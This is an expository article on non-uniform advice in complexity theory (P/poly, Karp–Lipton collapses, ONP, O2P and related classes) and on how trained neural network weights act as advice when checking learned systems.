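# Non-uniform advice and the verification of learned systems

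## Advice, uniformity and the kinds of help a checker can be given

In computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, *advice* is an extra string that an algorithm receives along with its input. The string may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The theory limits the string's length and the algorithm's running time, but not how hard the string was to find. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced the idea in the early 1980s. Theorists call a computation with advice *non-uniform* because a new string for each input length can amount to a new algorithm for each length.

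Trained models give this old notion a practical use. A training procedure adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters, the weights, until the network fits a body of data. Anyone who wants to rely on the network then has to find out whether it does what it should. The largest networks have about a trillion weights, and reading them seldom shows this. A checker therefore looks for help that someone prepared beforehand, such as a good list of test inputs or a proof that comes with the model. Complexity theory has exact results on how much prepared help can do, and they depend on details that are easy to blur in ordinary speech, above all what the helper knew when preparing it.

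### Circuits and advice strings

A decision problem, or *language*, is a set L of bit strings, and an algorithm decides L if it answers yes on the strings in L and no on all others. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constant c, it takes at most about n^c steps on every input of length n. P is the class of languages that polynomial-time algorithms decide. Such an algorithm is uniform, meaning that one program handles inputs of every length.

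A Boolean circuit, by contrast, has a fixed number of input bits and is built from AND, OR and NOT gates, wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Each circuit handles only one input length, so deciding a language takes a family of circuits C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on, where C_n handles the strings of length n. The family has polynomial size if C_n has at most about n^c gates for some constant c. The circuits for different lengths need not resemble each other.

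A language is in P/poly if a polynomial-time machine M can decide it with advice of polynomial length. For each n there is an advice string a_n such that M, given x and a_n, answers correctly for every x of length n. The same string is used for all 2^n inputs of length n. P/poly is exactly the class of languages with polynomial-size circuit families, and the proofs in both directions are short.

Suppose first that the circuits exist. Let a_n be a description of C_n. The machine M reads the description and evaluates the gates in order, which takes polynomial time.

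Now suppose that M and the advice exist, and that M takes T steps on inputs of length n. We can write the computation as a grid in which row t holds the contents of M's memory after t steps, along with its internal state and the position of its reading head. Each cell of row t+1 depends only on three neighbouring cells of row t, so the same small block of gates can compute every cell, and about T^2 copies of the block reproduce the whole run. The first row holds x and a_n, and since a_n is the same for all inputs of length n, its bits can go into the circuit as constants. Without advice, the same construction turns any polynomial-time program into a circuit family that another efficient program can print, and allowing advice adds the families that no efficient program can print.

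Some of those families cannot be computed by any program. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let U contain the string of n ones exactly when the n-th program halts. No algorithm decides U, because deciding it would solve the halting problem. But a machine given one bit of advice per input length can decide U. The bit a_n records whether the n-th program halts, and the machine rejects any string that contains a zero and otherwise outputs a_n.

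For most problems, however, advice is nearly useless, as counting circuits shows. There are 2^(2^n) different yes/no functions on n bits. Specifying a circuit with s gates means choosing a type for each gate and at most two sources from the s+n available, so there are at most (3(s+n)^2)^s such circuits. If s = 2^n/(3n), that is at most about 2^((2/3)·2^n) circuits for large n, enough to compute only a vanishing fraction of all functions. Claude Shannon's sharper count from 1949 shows that almost every function needs about 2^n/n gates, which is some 10^28 gates for n = 100. One bit of advice is enough for the halting language U only because U contains one hard question per length. A typical function has 2^n unrelated answers, too many for a polynomial number of bits to hold.

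### Replacing coin flips by a fixed string

Advice can replace randomness. Leonard Adleman proved this in 1978 for algorithms with one-sided error, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to BPP, the class of languages that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm decides with error probability at most 1/3 on every input.

The first step is to reduce the error by running the algorithm 18n times with fresh random bits and taking the majority answer. On average, at least two thirds of the runs are right, so the majority is wrong only if the share of right answers falls at least 1/6 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, limits the probability of this to exp(−2·18n·(1/6)^2) = e^(−n), which is smaller than 2^(−n).

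The random bits of all 18n runs form one long string R. For any input x, at most a fraction e^(−n) of the strings R lead the majority to a wrong answer. There are 2^n inputs of length n, so we can add up these fractions (the *union bound*) to see that at most 2^n·e^(−n) = (2/e)^n of the strings fail on at least one input. This fraction is less than 1, so at least one R is right on every input of length n. With that R as the advice, the algorithm no longer needs random bits.

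For n = 100, at most one string in about twenty trillion is bad, so a string drawn at random is almost certainly good. But the proof gives no fast way to confirm that a given string is good, since a direct test would go through all 2^100 inputs. The proof also fixes the algorithm before finding R. Someone who could choose the algorithm after seeing R could make it fail on exactly the runs that R prescribes. Both problems arise whenever a checker has to rely on a list of tests that someone else supplies.

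### In what sense trained weights are advice

Until recently, complexity theorists regarded non-uniformity mostly as a technicality. Sorting and shortest-path programs work at every input length without modification, and where advice did help, it was usually used to supply random bits. In an October 2025 post, *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that neural networks have changed this. Training is long and happens offline, but the trained network is a circuit with fixed weights that answers queries quickly, and those weights serve as advice. Fortnow used TC^0 as a rough model of a network. This is the class of polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits whose gates can also compute majority votes. Nobody has proved that non-uniform circuits of this kind cannot solve all of NEXP, the problems that nondeterministic machines solve in exponential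 time. Fortnow would be extremely surprised if they could solve even all of P, but he read the progress of AI as evidence that they are far stronger than anyone had expected.

A reader asked why one should assume constant depth when each new model seems to have more layers, and Fortnow conceded that asymptotic statements are hard to match with real systems. His later paper, *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), gives a better answer. It observes that a model with only about a hundred layers can carry out a long serial computation if it writes down intermediate steps, or writes and runs code. The paper also compares the number of parameters, about a trillion, with a context window of about a million tokens (the units of text a model reads). Fortnow places the parameter count between the square and the cube of the input length, "like polynomial advice". This comparison is only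 suggestive, because a polynomial bound describes how one quantity grows with another, and a single pair of numbers has no growth rate. Fortnow himself urges care about non-uniformity at a fixed length, and he gives other reasons for the analogy: training takes far more computation than answering a query, the weights are a lossy compression of the training data, and new weights make the same architecture compute in a different and better way.

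Two theorems show how weights can carry advice. The older one, from *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994), concerns recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another over time. Each network has a fixed, finite number of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. If all weights are rational numbers, the languages these networks can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in P, the same as for ordinary computers. If the weights may be arbitrary real numbers, the networks can decide exactly the languages in P/poly in polynomial time, and they need only one irrational weight to do so.

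The proof encodes an entire circuit family in the digits of that one weight. Siegelmann and Sontag write each circuit as a string over the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6. Each gate starts with a 0, followed by two digits for its type and one digit for each gate of the previous level, 4 if that gate feeds in and 2 if it does not. The digit 8 separates one circuit from the next, and the whole infinite string is the weight's base-9 expansion. Since only even digits occur, the possible values have gaps between them, and a simple clipped sum can extract one digit at a time. Given an input of length n, a universal network of about 1,000 units reads the digits until it reaches the n-th circuit, then simulates it. If the circuits have size S(n), this takes on the order of n·S(n)^2 steps. Conversely, T steps of computation depend on only about the first T digits of each weight, so a circuit simulating the network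 can include those digits as constants.

The extra power comes entirely from infinite precision, which no machine has. The advice in this result is the sequence of digits that the network can read in its running time. Feedforward networks pass signals once from input to output. *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) shows that when such networks have constant depth and piecewise-linear units, rational weights with polynomially many bits can replace arbitrary real weights. The weights then form a string of polynomial length, as the definition of advice requires.

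*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more recent theorem about transformers, the architecture behind current language models, at realistic precision. It compares constant-depth transformers that answer immediately with ones that first produce a chain of thought, a sequence of intermediate tokens. With a constant number of bits per number, transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in AC^0, a class that excludes even deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With polynomially many intermediate tokens and a vector of logarithmic size for each token, the same architecture decides exactly the problems in P/poly.

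Li and colleagues' construction simulates a given circuit one gate per token. A transformer has a learned vector for each position in the text, and they use it to store the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates that feed it. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, fetches the outputs of those two gates. A small feedforward layer combines them, and the model writes the result as its next token. The position vectors hold the circuit description, so the weights contain the advice. Li and colleagues let the transformer differ for every input length, and they point out that most earlier work on transformers with intermediate steps studied uniform versions. They also trained small models on serial tasks. When the task was to compose a sequence of permutations of five objects, models without a chain of thought mostly stayed near 20 per cent accuracy,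 the level of guessing, while models with one learned the task.

### Data as a restricted kind of advice

Weights come from data, and *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang et al., 2020) defines a class, BPP/samp, for studying what the data alone contribute. In this class, a randomised polynomial-time machine receives its input x and a polynomial number of labelled examples. The examples are strings of the same length as x, drawn by an efficient sampling program, each with the correct answer attached. The machine must be right on every x with probability at least 2/3.

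Labelled examples can help an algorithm decide languages that no algorithm can decide alone. For the halting language U, the sampler only has to print the string of n ones with its label, which is the bit the algorithm needs. But examples are never more powerful than ordinary advice. Huang and colleagues use Adleman's argument to prove that BPP/samp lies inside P/poly. They run the learner 18n times on independent training sets and take the majority answer. By the union bound, some fixed choice of 18n training sets and random strings works for all inputs of length n, and this choice can be given as the advice.

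They left open whether the inclusion is strict. *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2024) proved that it is. The proof starts from a family of functions that no efficient learner masters on all inputs and builds a language on which each learner fails at some input length. To see why this works, consider a language that contains exactly one string z_n of each length n. With z_n as advice, the problem is trivial. For any sampler and learner, if n is large, the sampler gives almost no probability to most strings of length n. Let u and v be two of these strings. Whether z_n is u or v, the learner will almost certainly see only examples labelled "no", so it behaves nearly the same way on input u in both cases. The correct answer on u differs between the cases, so the learner is wrong in one of them, and z_n is chosen to match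 that case. There are countably many pairs of samplers and learners, so each pair can be assigned its own length at which it fails.

The weakness disappears if someone can tailor the distribution of examples to the problem. Pérez-Guijarro encodes q bits of advice in the sampling frequencies. The z-th string appears with probability p if the z-th bit is 0 and with probability 2p if it is 1. About 1,200·q^3 samples are enough to recover all the bits with probability at least 2/3, without using the labels. Anyone who can freely choose the data distribution can therefore send any message of polynomial length, even if all the labels are correct.

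### The objection that training is uniform

One objection is that an actual network is a single finite object produced by one short, ordinary program. A reader of Fortnow's post similarly argued that these systems have so far solved the kinds of problems that humans solve, so perhaps an algorithm can find a suitable circuit, or something close to it, whenever one exists.

Any function on inputs of bounded length is in P, because a program can store all the function's values in a table. Asking whether networks belong to P or to P/poly therefore makes sense only for a sequence of networks that take inputs of increasing length, not for a single network.

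The part about uniformity is correct within limits. If training used no outside data and took polynomial time, one could retrain the network for every query, and the whole procedure would be an ordinary randomised algorithm. Storing the weights would save time but would not enlarge the class of solvable problems. Fortnow grants that the learning process is typically uniform and that calling its running time exponential would be a stretch. Strictly speaking, then, any power the weights have beyond BPP comes from the data, because labels may record facts about the world that no efficient procedure computes.

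Some theory covers the cases in between. *LEARN-uniform* circuits are those that a polynomial-time learning algorithm can construct. *LEARN-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds and Provability in Bounded Arithmetic* proves limits on them, some unconditional, although for unrestricted circuits theorists cannot even rule out that all of NP has circuits of size n^3. *On Bounded Advice Classes* (2024) treats advice that a machine of limited power has to produce, including training examples from a quantum computer. Because these examples are random, the natural containment is in a class with random advice. Containment in a class with a fixed advice string requires a much stronger machine than a quantum computer to choose the string. Adleman's argument leaves the same gap between proving that a good string exists and finding one.

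Cryptography widens the gap further. Fortnow gives the example of pairs (f(x), x), where f is a cipher such as AES with a secret key. With the key as advice, a polynomial-time machine can compute the probability of any pair. Learning to do so from examples would break the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, excellent weights for this task exist but no efficient training procedure will find them.

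The objection matters much less to someone who checks models. A checker that must handle any weights a stranger submits faces an arbitrary circuit, and it gains nothing from the fact that honest training would have been uniform. The phrase "weights are advice" is dangerous mainly because it can confuse readers about whose advice the weights are. They are advice to the network, and the checker must treat them as part of what it is testing.

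### Proofs, with and without a dialogue

Help can also come as a proof, and the basic class for this kind of help is NP. A language L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that every x in L has some polynomial-length string w that V accepts together with x, and no x outside L has one. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a Boolean formula's variables makes the formula true. The assignment is the proof. Questions of the opposite form, whether no such string exists, make up the class coNP.

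Alternating the two kinds of condition gives the polynomial hierarchy, PH. Its second level contains statements of the form "there is a u such that for all v, V accepts (x, u, v)", and their negations. Each later level adds another quantifier. Most theorists believe that each level is strictly larger than the one below, so many arguments treat an assumption as probably false if it would make the hierarchy collapse to a fixed level. The Karp–Lipton theorem shows that the hierarchy would collapse in this way if polynomial advice were enough for satisfiability, so such advice is almost certainly not enough.

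A verifier that may flip coins and tolerate a small chance of error can make more use of a prover. László Babai named the two parties Merlin, who has unlimited power and may lie, and Arthur, who has polynomial time and a coin. In the class MA, Merlin sends one message before Arthur flips his coins and checks it. In AM, Arthur flips his coins first and shows them to Merlin, whose reply can depend on them. Adleman's argument also applies to AM. For each input length, some fixed sequence of coin flips works for every input, so Arthur can take those flips as advice and then needs only Merlin's reply. AM therefore lies inside NP/poly, which combines advice with a short proof.

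A general *interactive proof* allows a prover and verifier to exchange polynomially many messages. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover makes the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and sound, meaning that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repetition makes both errors as small as one likes. IP is the class of languages with such proofs. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Showing that PSPACE contains IP is routine, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible dialogue and compute the best prover's chance of success. The reverse containment was a surprise, since PSPACE contains the entire polynomial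 hierarchy. Its proof relies on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum over exponentially many terms.

That protocol and several later methods depend on one fact about polynomials. Let F be a finite field, for example the numbers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101, and let g be a polynomial over F of total degree d that is not identically zero. Then g is zero on at most a d/|F| share of all points. This is trivial if d is at least |F|. Otherwise, there is a direction in which the highest-degree part of g is not zero. Along any line in that direction, g is a polynomial in one variable of degree exactly d, so it has at most d zeros among the line's |F| points. The parallel lines in that direction cover the whole space, so the bound holds overall. The difference of two distinct polynomials of degree at most d is itself a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so the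 two disagree at almost every point when |F| is much larger than d.

To use this on an ordinary table of bits, one first turns the table into a polynomial. The *low-degree extension* of a function on n bits is the polynomial over F that agrees with the function on all 0/1 inputs and has degree at most one in each variable. With two bits, "exactly one of x and y is 1" has the extension x(1−y) + (1−x)y = x + y − 2xy, and "at least one is 1" has the extension x + y − xy. The tables of these two functions differ in one of their four entries, the one for x = y = 1. Over the field with 101 elements, the extensions differ by xy, so they agree only where x or y is zero, which is at 201 of the 10,201 points, or just under 2 per cent. A checker that compares the tables at a random entry misses the difference three times in four. If it compares the extensions at a random point, it misses the difference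 about one time in fifty. It is difficult to obtain an extension's value at that point without reading the whole table, and the protocols exist to solve this problem.

### What the help depends on, and what it supports

A checker can be given several kinds of help, which differ in what they may depend on. From here on, *advice* means a string that depends only on the input length. A *certificate* depends on the system that the checker examines, but not on the input. A *per-input proof* is a message or dialogue that supports one answer on one input. Some authors also call certificates "advice".

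| Help | What it may depend on | What one copy can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The input length | All systems and all inputs of that length |
| Certificate | The system | All inputs to that system |
| Per-input proof | The system and the input | One answer |

The definition of P/poly also assumes that the advice is correct, and a wrong string may produce any answers. Goldreich and Meir (2014), in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, study proofs in which one string serves every true claim of a given length, but the verifier must still guard against false claims. The polynomial-time version is called ONP, which *Class Description*, a mirrored page of the online catalogue Complexity Zoo, describes as P with untrusted advice. Every language in ONP is also in NP, because the string can serve as an ordinary proof. The halting language U, for which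 a single trusted bit was enough, therefore cannot be decided with untrusted advice of this kind.

Advice may also be public or secret. Suppose a checker uses a list of test inputs for a *black-box check*, which examines a system's answers but not its weights. If the system's maker knows the list, they can build a system that is right on the list and wrong elsewhere. If the checker draws the list at random and keeps it secret, the system has to be fixed before the tests are known, as in Adleman's proof. A system that errs on 1 per cent of inputs will then pass 500 independent random tests with a probability of about 0.7 per cent, but one that errs on one input in a trillion will nearly always pass.

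Each kind of help given to a checker supports a particular claim. For example, a network that is supposed to say whether a 64-bit number is prime might answer "prime" for some number N. The *answer claim* is that N is prime. The *execution claim* is that the network with these weights outputs "prime" on N, which matters when the network runs on somebody else's computer. A *global claim* is that the network is right on all 64-bit numbers, or on nearly all, and so meets its *specification*, the function or property that it is supposed to satisfy. The answer claim can be true while the execution claim is false if a remote operator secretly runs another network that needs less computation and happens to be right about N. If the network is faulty, the execution claim can be true while the answer claim is false. The global claim for all inputs, together with the execution claim, implies the answer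 claim. One wrong answer refutes that global claim, but verifying individual answers establishes it only if all 2^64 are verified.

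## Checking an untrusted circuit for satisfiability

Suppose someone hands over a Boolean circuit C of modest size and claims that it decides satisfiability, or SAT, for all formulas of length n. A correct circuit would be extremely valuable, because no known algorithm decides SAT in polynomial time. SAT is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a polynomial-time translation turns any question in NP into a question about whether a formula is satisfiable, so a family of such circuits would answer every question in NP. C depends only on the length of the formulas, which makes it advice in the strict sense, but its recipient has no reason to believe that it works.

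### How a "yes" answer checks itself

Take a formula φ with three variables:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (not x or not z).

Suppose C outputs "yes" on φ. The checker can verify this without trusting C by using C to search for a satisfying assignment. It first sets x to true. This reduces the formula to "z and (not y or not z) and not z", which is a contradiction, so a correct circuit outputs "no". The checker therefore sets x to false, which leaves "y and (not y or not z)". Setting y to true leaves "not z", and C outputs "yes". Setting z to true would make "not z" false, so z must be false. Finally, the checker substitutes x = false, y = true, z = false into φ and confirms that all four clauses hold.

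SAT is *self-reducible*, meaning that a question about one formula reduces to questions about smaller formulas, which the checker can pad back to length n. If φ has m variables, the search queries C at most m+1 times and then evaluates φ once on the resulting assignment. If C errs, the search may end at an assignment that does not satisfy φ, and the checker then discards the "yes". So the search never accepts an unsatisfiable formula, whoever built C. If C is correct, the search finds an assignment for every satisfiable formula. The procedure is a polynomial-size circuit, called a *search circuit*, that outputs an assignment rather than the single bit C outputs.

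When the circuit answers "no", the checker has no assignment to substitute into the formula. It can still check whether the circuit's answers are consistent, since φ is unsatisfiable exactly when both of its halves are, the one with x true and the one with x false. But a fake circuit could output "no" on every formula that still contains a variable. Its answers would be inconsistent only at formulas with a single variable left, where the checker can try both values itself. Our φ leads to four such formulas, and only one exposes the fake, namely "not z", which remains when x is false and y is true. A formula with 100 variables leads to 2^99 of them, and perhaps only one exposes the fake. To find it, the checker would have to find the satisfying assignment without the circuit's help. A short proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula would put coNP inside NP, which most theorists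 consider false, and trusted advice would probably not change that.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

By Karp and Lipton's theorem, if NP is in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. They credited this sharp form to Michael Sipser. The proof uses little more than the search circuit.

Start from a statement with two quantifiers about an input a:

for every x there is a y such that V(a, x, y) accepts.

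Here V is a polynomial-time verifier, and x and y have polynomial length. Once a and x are fixed, the question whether a suitable y exists belongs to NP, so it translates into a formula whose satisfying assignments encode the suitable strings y. If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, there is also a search circuit S of polynomial size that outputs a suitable y for every pair (a, x) that has one. This S depends only on the lengths of the strings. The original statement is therefore equivalent to a new one:

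there is a circuit S such that for every x, V(a, x, S(a, x)) accepts.

If the original statement is true, the correct search circuit makes the new one true. Conversely, if some circuit S makes the new statement true, then S(a, x) is a suitable y for each x, so the original statement holds. This is true wherever S came from and whether or not it solves SAT in general.

A statement of the form "for all, there exists" can now be rewritten in the form "there exists, for all". In a third-level statement, "there is a u such that for all v there is a w", this changes the last two quantifiers to "there is an S such that for all v". A single guess can then supply both u and S, which leaves a second-level statement. Repeating the step reduces every higher level to the second.

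The new statement describes how to use untrusted advice by guessing a circuit and then testing it. The guess is a single string of polynomial length. The test is harder because it must cover every x. If a search circuit is faulty, a short proof can show this by giving a formula that the circuit fails to satisfy and an assignment that satisfies the formula. A machine can therefore test the circuit with one query to an NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any question in NP in a single step. The query asks whether such a pair exists, and the circuit passes if the answer is "no". But if the oracle is only another circuit from the same untrusted source, built for longer formulas, that "no" is as doubtful as the "no" answers the test was meant to verify.

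The theorem is evidence only against circuits that are correct on all formulas of every length, so a solver that errs on rare formulas, or that works at one particular length, does not contradict it.

### One proof for every input of a given length

Goldreich and Meir use untrusted advice to study P/poly from the standpoint of uniform complexity. P/poly allows advice that no program can compute. If a polynomial-time program had to compute the advice from the input length, the class would be just P. Goldreich and Meir consider an intermediate condition, where a verifier must be able to confirm the advice even if nobody can compute it quickly.

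ONP, which Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams introduced in 2009, is the simplest class of this kind. A language L is in ONP if there is a polynomial-time verifier V and, for each n, one string w_n such that V accepts (x, w_n) for every x in L of length n. If x is not in L, V must reject (x, w) for every string w. The honest prover is *input-oblivious*, meaning it must choose the proof knowing only n, but a dishonest prover may see x first.

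Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams proved that ONP equals NP exactly when NP lies in P/poly. If ONP equals NP, then NP lies in P/poly because w_n can serve as ordinary trusted advice. Conversely, if NP lies in P/poly, w_n can describe a correct search circuit for SAT. The verifier runs the circuit it is given on the formula and checks whether the resulting assignment satisfies the formula, so an incorrect circuit cannot make it accept an unsatisfiable formula. The open question of whether NP has polynomial-size circuits is therefore equivalent to whether two classes defined by uniform algorithms, ONP and NP, are equal.

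The argument needs the search circuit, and this limits it. Goldreich and Meir point out that it does not show that ONP contains every problem in both NP and P/poly. For a problem that is not NP-complete, a circuit may decide correctly without helping anyone to find a proof. Composite numbers illustrate the gap: a polynomial-time algorithm recognises them, but nobody knows how to turn its answers into factors. (Compositeness is in ONP anyway, since the verifier can run that algorithm and ignore the proof.)

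ONP also contains RP, the class of languages with randomised polynomial-time algorithms that accept each input in the language with probability at least 1/2 and never accept an input outside it. Adleman's argument shows that, for each n, some fixed string of coin flips makes repeated runs of the algorithm accept every input of length n in the language. Nobody has to trust this string, because a bad one can only make the algorithm miss an input that it should accept. BPP algorithms can err in both directions, so a bad string could also make them accept an input outside the language. Goldreich and Meir leave open whether every problem in both BPP and NP is in ONP.

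If an NP language has only polynomially many members of each length, the list of their proofs is a universal proof, so the language is in ONP. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) gives a natural example, the problem of deciding whether an n-by-m grid can be coloured with c colours so that no square has all its corners in one colour. When n, m and c are written as strings of ones, there are only polynomially many inputs of each length, so a list of colourings can prove every yes answer. No efficient algorithm for this problem is known, randomised or not. It is open whether ONP also contains every NP language that includes all but polynomially many strings of each length. A trusted list of the exceptions decides such a language, but a dishonest helper could leave an exception off the list, and the verifier would then accept it.

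A language is in Scott Aaronson's class YP if both it and its complement are in ONP. One untrusted advice string then proves every "yes" answer for inputs of a given length, and another proves every "no". The verifier checks the advice anew for each input. Aaronson and Andrew Drucker defined a stricter class, YP\*, in work on quantum advice. In YP\*, a polynomial-time test examines the advice without the input, and any string that passes must be correct for all inputs of that length, so the advice needs checking only once. YP\* lies inside YP because a verifier can run the test first and then use the advice.

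Such a test becomes much more powerful if the verifier can interact with the prover. Goldreich and Meir define a class OIP in which the dialogue takes place before either party receives the input, and they prove that it contains exactly the languages in both PSPACE and P/poly. The prover sends a circuit for inputs of length n and then proves interactively that it is right on all 2^n of them. A machine with polynomial memory can check that claim by going through the inputs one at a time, so the claim has an interactive proof by the theorem IP = PSPACE. For the stranger's SAT circuit, such a proof would establish, up to a small probability of error, that the circuit is right on every input of length n, and the checker could then rely on its "no" answers as well. For large n, however, the honest prover would need more computing power than anyone has.

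### Two provers who disagree

Competition between two provers can also make a "no" answer trustworthy. For a language in S2P, one prover argues that x is in the language and the other that it is not. Each sends a string to a polynomial-time verifier, and the prover who is right must have a string that convinces the verifier whatever the opponent sends. If this winning string must depend only on the length of x, the class is O2P.

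Samik Sengupta observed that if SAT has small circuits, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to S2P. Both provers send circuits for SAT. Given a formula, the verifier uses each circuit in turn to search for a satisfying assignment, and treats the formula as satisfiable if either search succeeds. No circuit can produce a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable formula, and the honest prover's circuit leads to one whenever one exists. The verifier is therefore right on every formula without learning which prover is honest.

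With this combined circuit D, the verifier can decide any language in the hierarchy. For example, suppose the verifier must decide whether there is a u such that for all v, V(x, u, v) accepts. For a given u, it replaces the inner part with the test "D finds no v that makes V reject", which runs in polynomial time. Whether some u passes this test is again a question in NP, so the verifier can use D to decide it, on somewhat longer inputs. Each further quantifier takes one more round of replacement. Since the honest circuits depend only on the length of x, the same argument gives the collapse to O2P, which Venkatesan Chakaravarthy and Sambuddha Roy published in 2006.

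These classes satisfy RP ⊆ ONP ⊆ O2P ⊆ P/poly. The middle inclusion holds because an ONP verifier can serve as an O2P verifier that ignores the second prover. The last holds because a P/poly algorithm can take both honest strings as trusted advice and run the O2P verifier on them.

| Class | Honest help for length n | What a false string can do |
|---|---|---|
| P/poly | One string that is right for every input | Cause any wrong answer |
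| ONP | One string that proves every true claim | Leave a true claim unproved |
| YP | One string for all "yes" answers and one for all "no" answers | Leave the machine without an answer |
| YP\* | One string that passes a test made without the input | Nothing, because the test rejects it |
| O2P | One string for each side that no opposing string can beat | Lose to the honest string of the other side |

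Every language in O2P has circuits of some polynomial size, but no single exponent covers all of them. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich proved that for every k there is an explicit language in O2P that circuits of size n^k cannot decide. For larger classes, such results usually come from a case distinction. If NP has no polynomial-size circuits, then any class that contains NP has a language that circuits of size n^k cannot decide. If NP does have them, the polynomial hierarchy collapses into the class, and Ravi Kannan showed that the hierarchy contains such a language for every k. This reasoning fails for O2P because O2P lies inside P/poly, so it can contain NP only if NP has polynomial-size circuits.

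Gajulapalli and colleagues use a counting argument instead. A circuit with s gates can be described in about s·log s bits. On the first s·log s + 1 inputs, there are twice as many possible patterns of answers as there are descriptions, so there is at least one pattern that no circuit of size s produces. The proof sets s = n^k and defines the hard language to follow one of these missing patterns. The difficulty is choosing the same missing pattern every time. A procedure from earlier work does this with two competing provers, and because the pattern depends only on n, the provers' strings can also depend only on n.

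### Generating the advice, testing it and using it

In another line of work, a machine finds the circuit. In 1996 Nader Bshouty and colleagues gave a learning algorithm that proposes circuits and revises them whenever it receives an input on which they fail. For SAT, an NP oracle can find such inputs, and the learner reaches a correct circuit in expected polynomial time. Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe used this in 1998 to bring the hierarchy's collapse down to ZPP with an NP oracle. ZPP is randomised polynomial time in which the machine never gives a wrong answer but may occasionally output "don't know". In 2011 Chakaravarthy and Roy brought the collapse to deterministic polynomial time with an oracle for Merlin–Arthur questions.

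For years nobody knew how this last class compared with S2P and O2P. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, proved that it lies inside S2P. They also showed that the hierarchy would collapse to the class's input-oblivious version, in which Merlin's proof depends only on the length of the question, and that this version lies inside O2P. *Class Description* cites an oracle that Christopher Wilson constructed in 1985, relative to which the hierarchy does not collapse as far as polynomial time with an NP oracle. An argument that works relative to every oracle therefore cannot prove that deeper collapse.

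The smallest collapse so far appears in a preprint of November 2026, *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026). It separates three jobs that earlier proofs had mixed together:

- A *generator* receives only the input length n, written as a string of n ones, and computes an advice string a.
- A *tester* receives n and a. It has to accept every string that the generator may output, and it may accept only strings that are right for all inputs of length n.
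- A *decoder* receives the actual input x together with a, and decides whether x is in the language.

Several older classes fit this scheme. P/poly has a polynomial-time decoder, no tester, and a generator that need not be computable. Adding a polynomial-time tester gives YP\*.

The new class, OM, has a generator that runs in polynomial time with an oracle. The oracle answers restricted Merlin–Arthur questions: for each length, one proof does at least as well as any other on every question and every outcome of Arthur's coin flips. The decoder is an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm with no oracle. The definition gives the tester no oracle either, but the tester is not an efficient algorithm. It belongs to coONP, so for each n a single string can be used to verify every rejection. A polynomial-time machine needs an ONP oracle to carry out the test.

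Hirsch and Volkovich prove that if NP is in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy equals OM. They first show that it collapses to the class OMIN, where the advice for length n is the smallest string in some ordering of all strings of a certain polynomial length. A fast program can compare any two strings in this ordering. The minimum comes before every other candidate, so this single string can be used to refute all the false ones. Testing whether a candidate is the minimum is therefore in coONP.

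The generator still has to find this minimum, and the search circuit helps by also serving as Merlin's universal proof. Arthur first draws his random strings, then runs the circuit to look for a message from Merlin that passes on all of them, and checks its output. A correct circuit finds such a message whenever one exists, so no other proof can do better. Under the assumption, the generator's restricted oracle is therefore as strong as a general Merlin–Arthur oracle. By the 2011 collapse, the generator can use such an oracle to compute the minimum bit by bit.

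The collapse depends on an assumption that most theorists believe is false. But OM also lies inside three earlier collapse classes without any assumption, and each inclusion runs the generator differently. Running the generator with its own oracle gives a polynomial-time algorithm with restricted Merlin–Arthur questions. Replacing that oracle with one based on orderings makes the advice unique and puts the language in OMIN. The third inclusion uses random sampling and an ONP oracle to estimate the original oracle's answers. The generator then produces a legal string with probability at least 3/4, and the tester rejects illegal ones, so the algorithm outputs "don't know" where it might otherwise err. This puts OM inside ZPP with an ONP oracle, and only this inclusion uses the tester.

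Later the same month, Hirsch (2026), in *A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies*, proved another unconditional result. If a polynomial-time machine with an NP oracle can compute the advice for a language from the input length alone, then the language also has a generator, tester and decoder for which exactly one string passes the test. Hirsch handles "no" answers, which cannot be verified, by comparing records of the oracle's answers. Each record lists the answers in order, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", followed by a proof for each "yes". A forger cannot change a true 0 to a 1, because no proof exists. The first false answer in a forged record is therefore a 0 where the true record has a 1, so the true record is larger in dictionary order. Among records with the same answers, the one with the largest proofs counts as the true one, so a single record refutes all the others.

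Both November papers are preprints whose text and proofs were developed with help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Hirsch and Volkovich used Astra to check their results and Opus to draft the paper, and report verifying all of it themselves.

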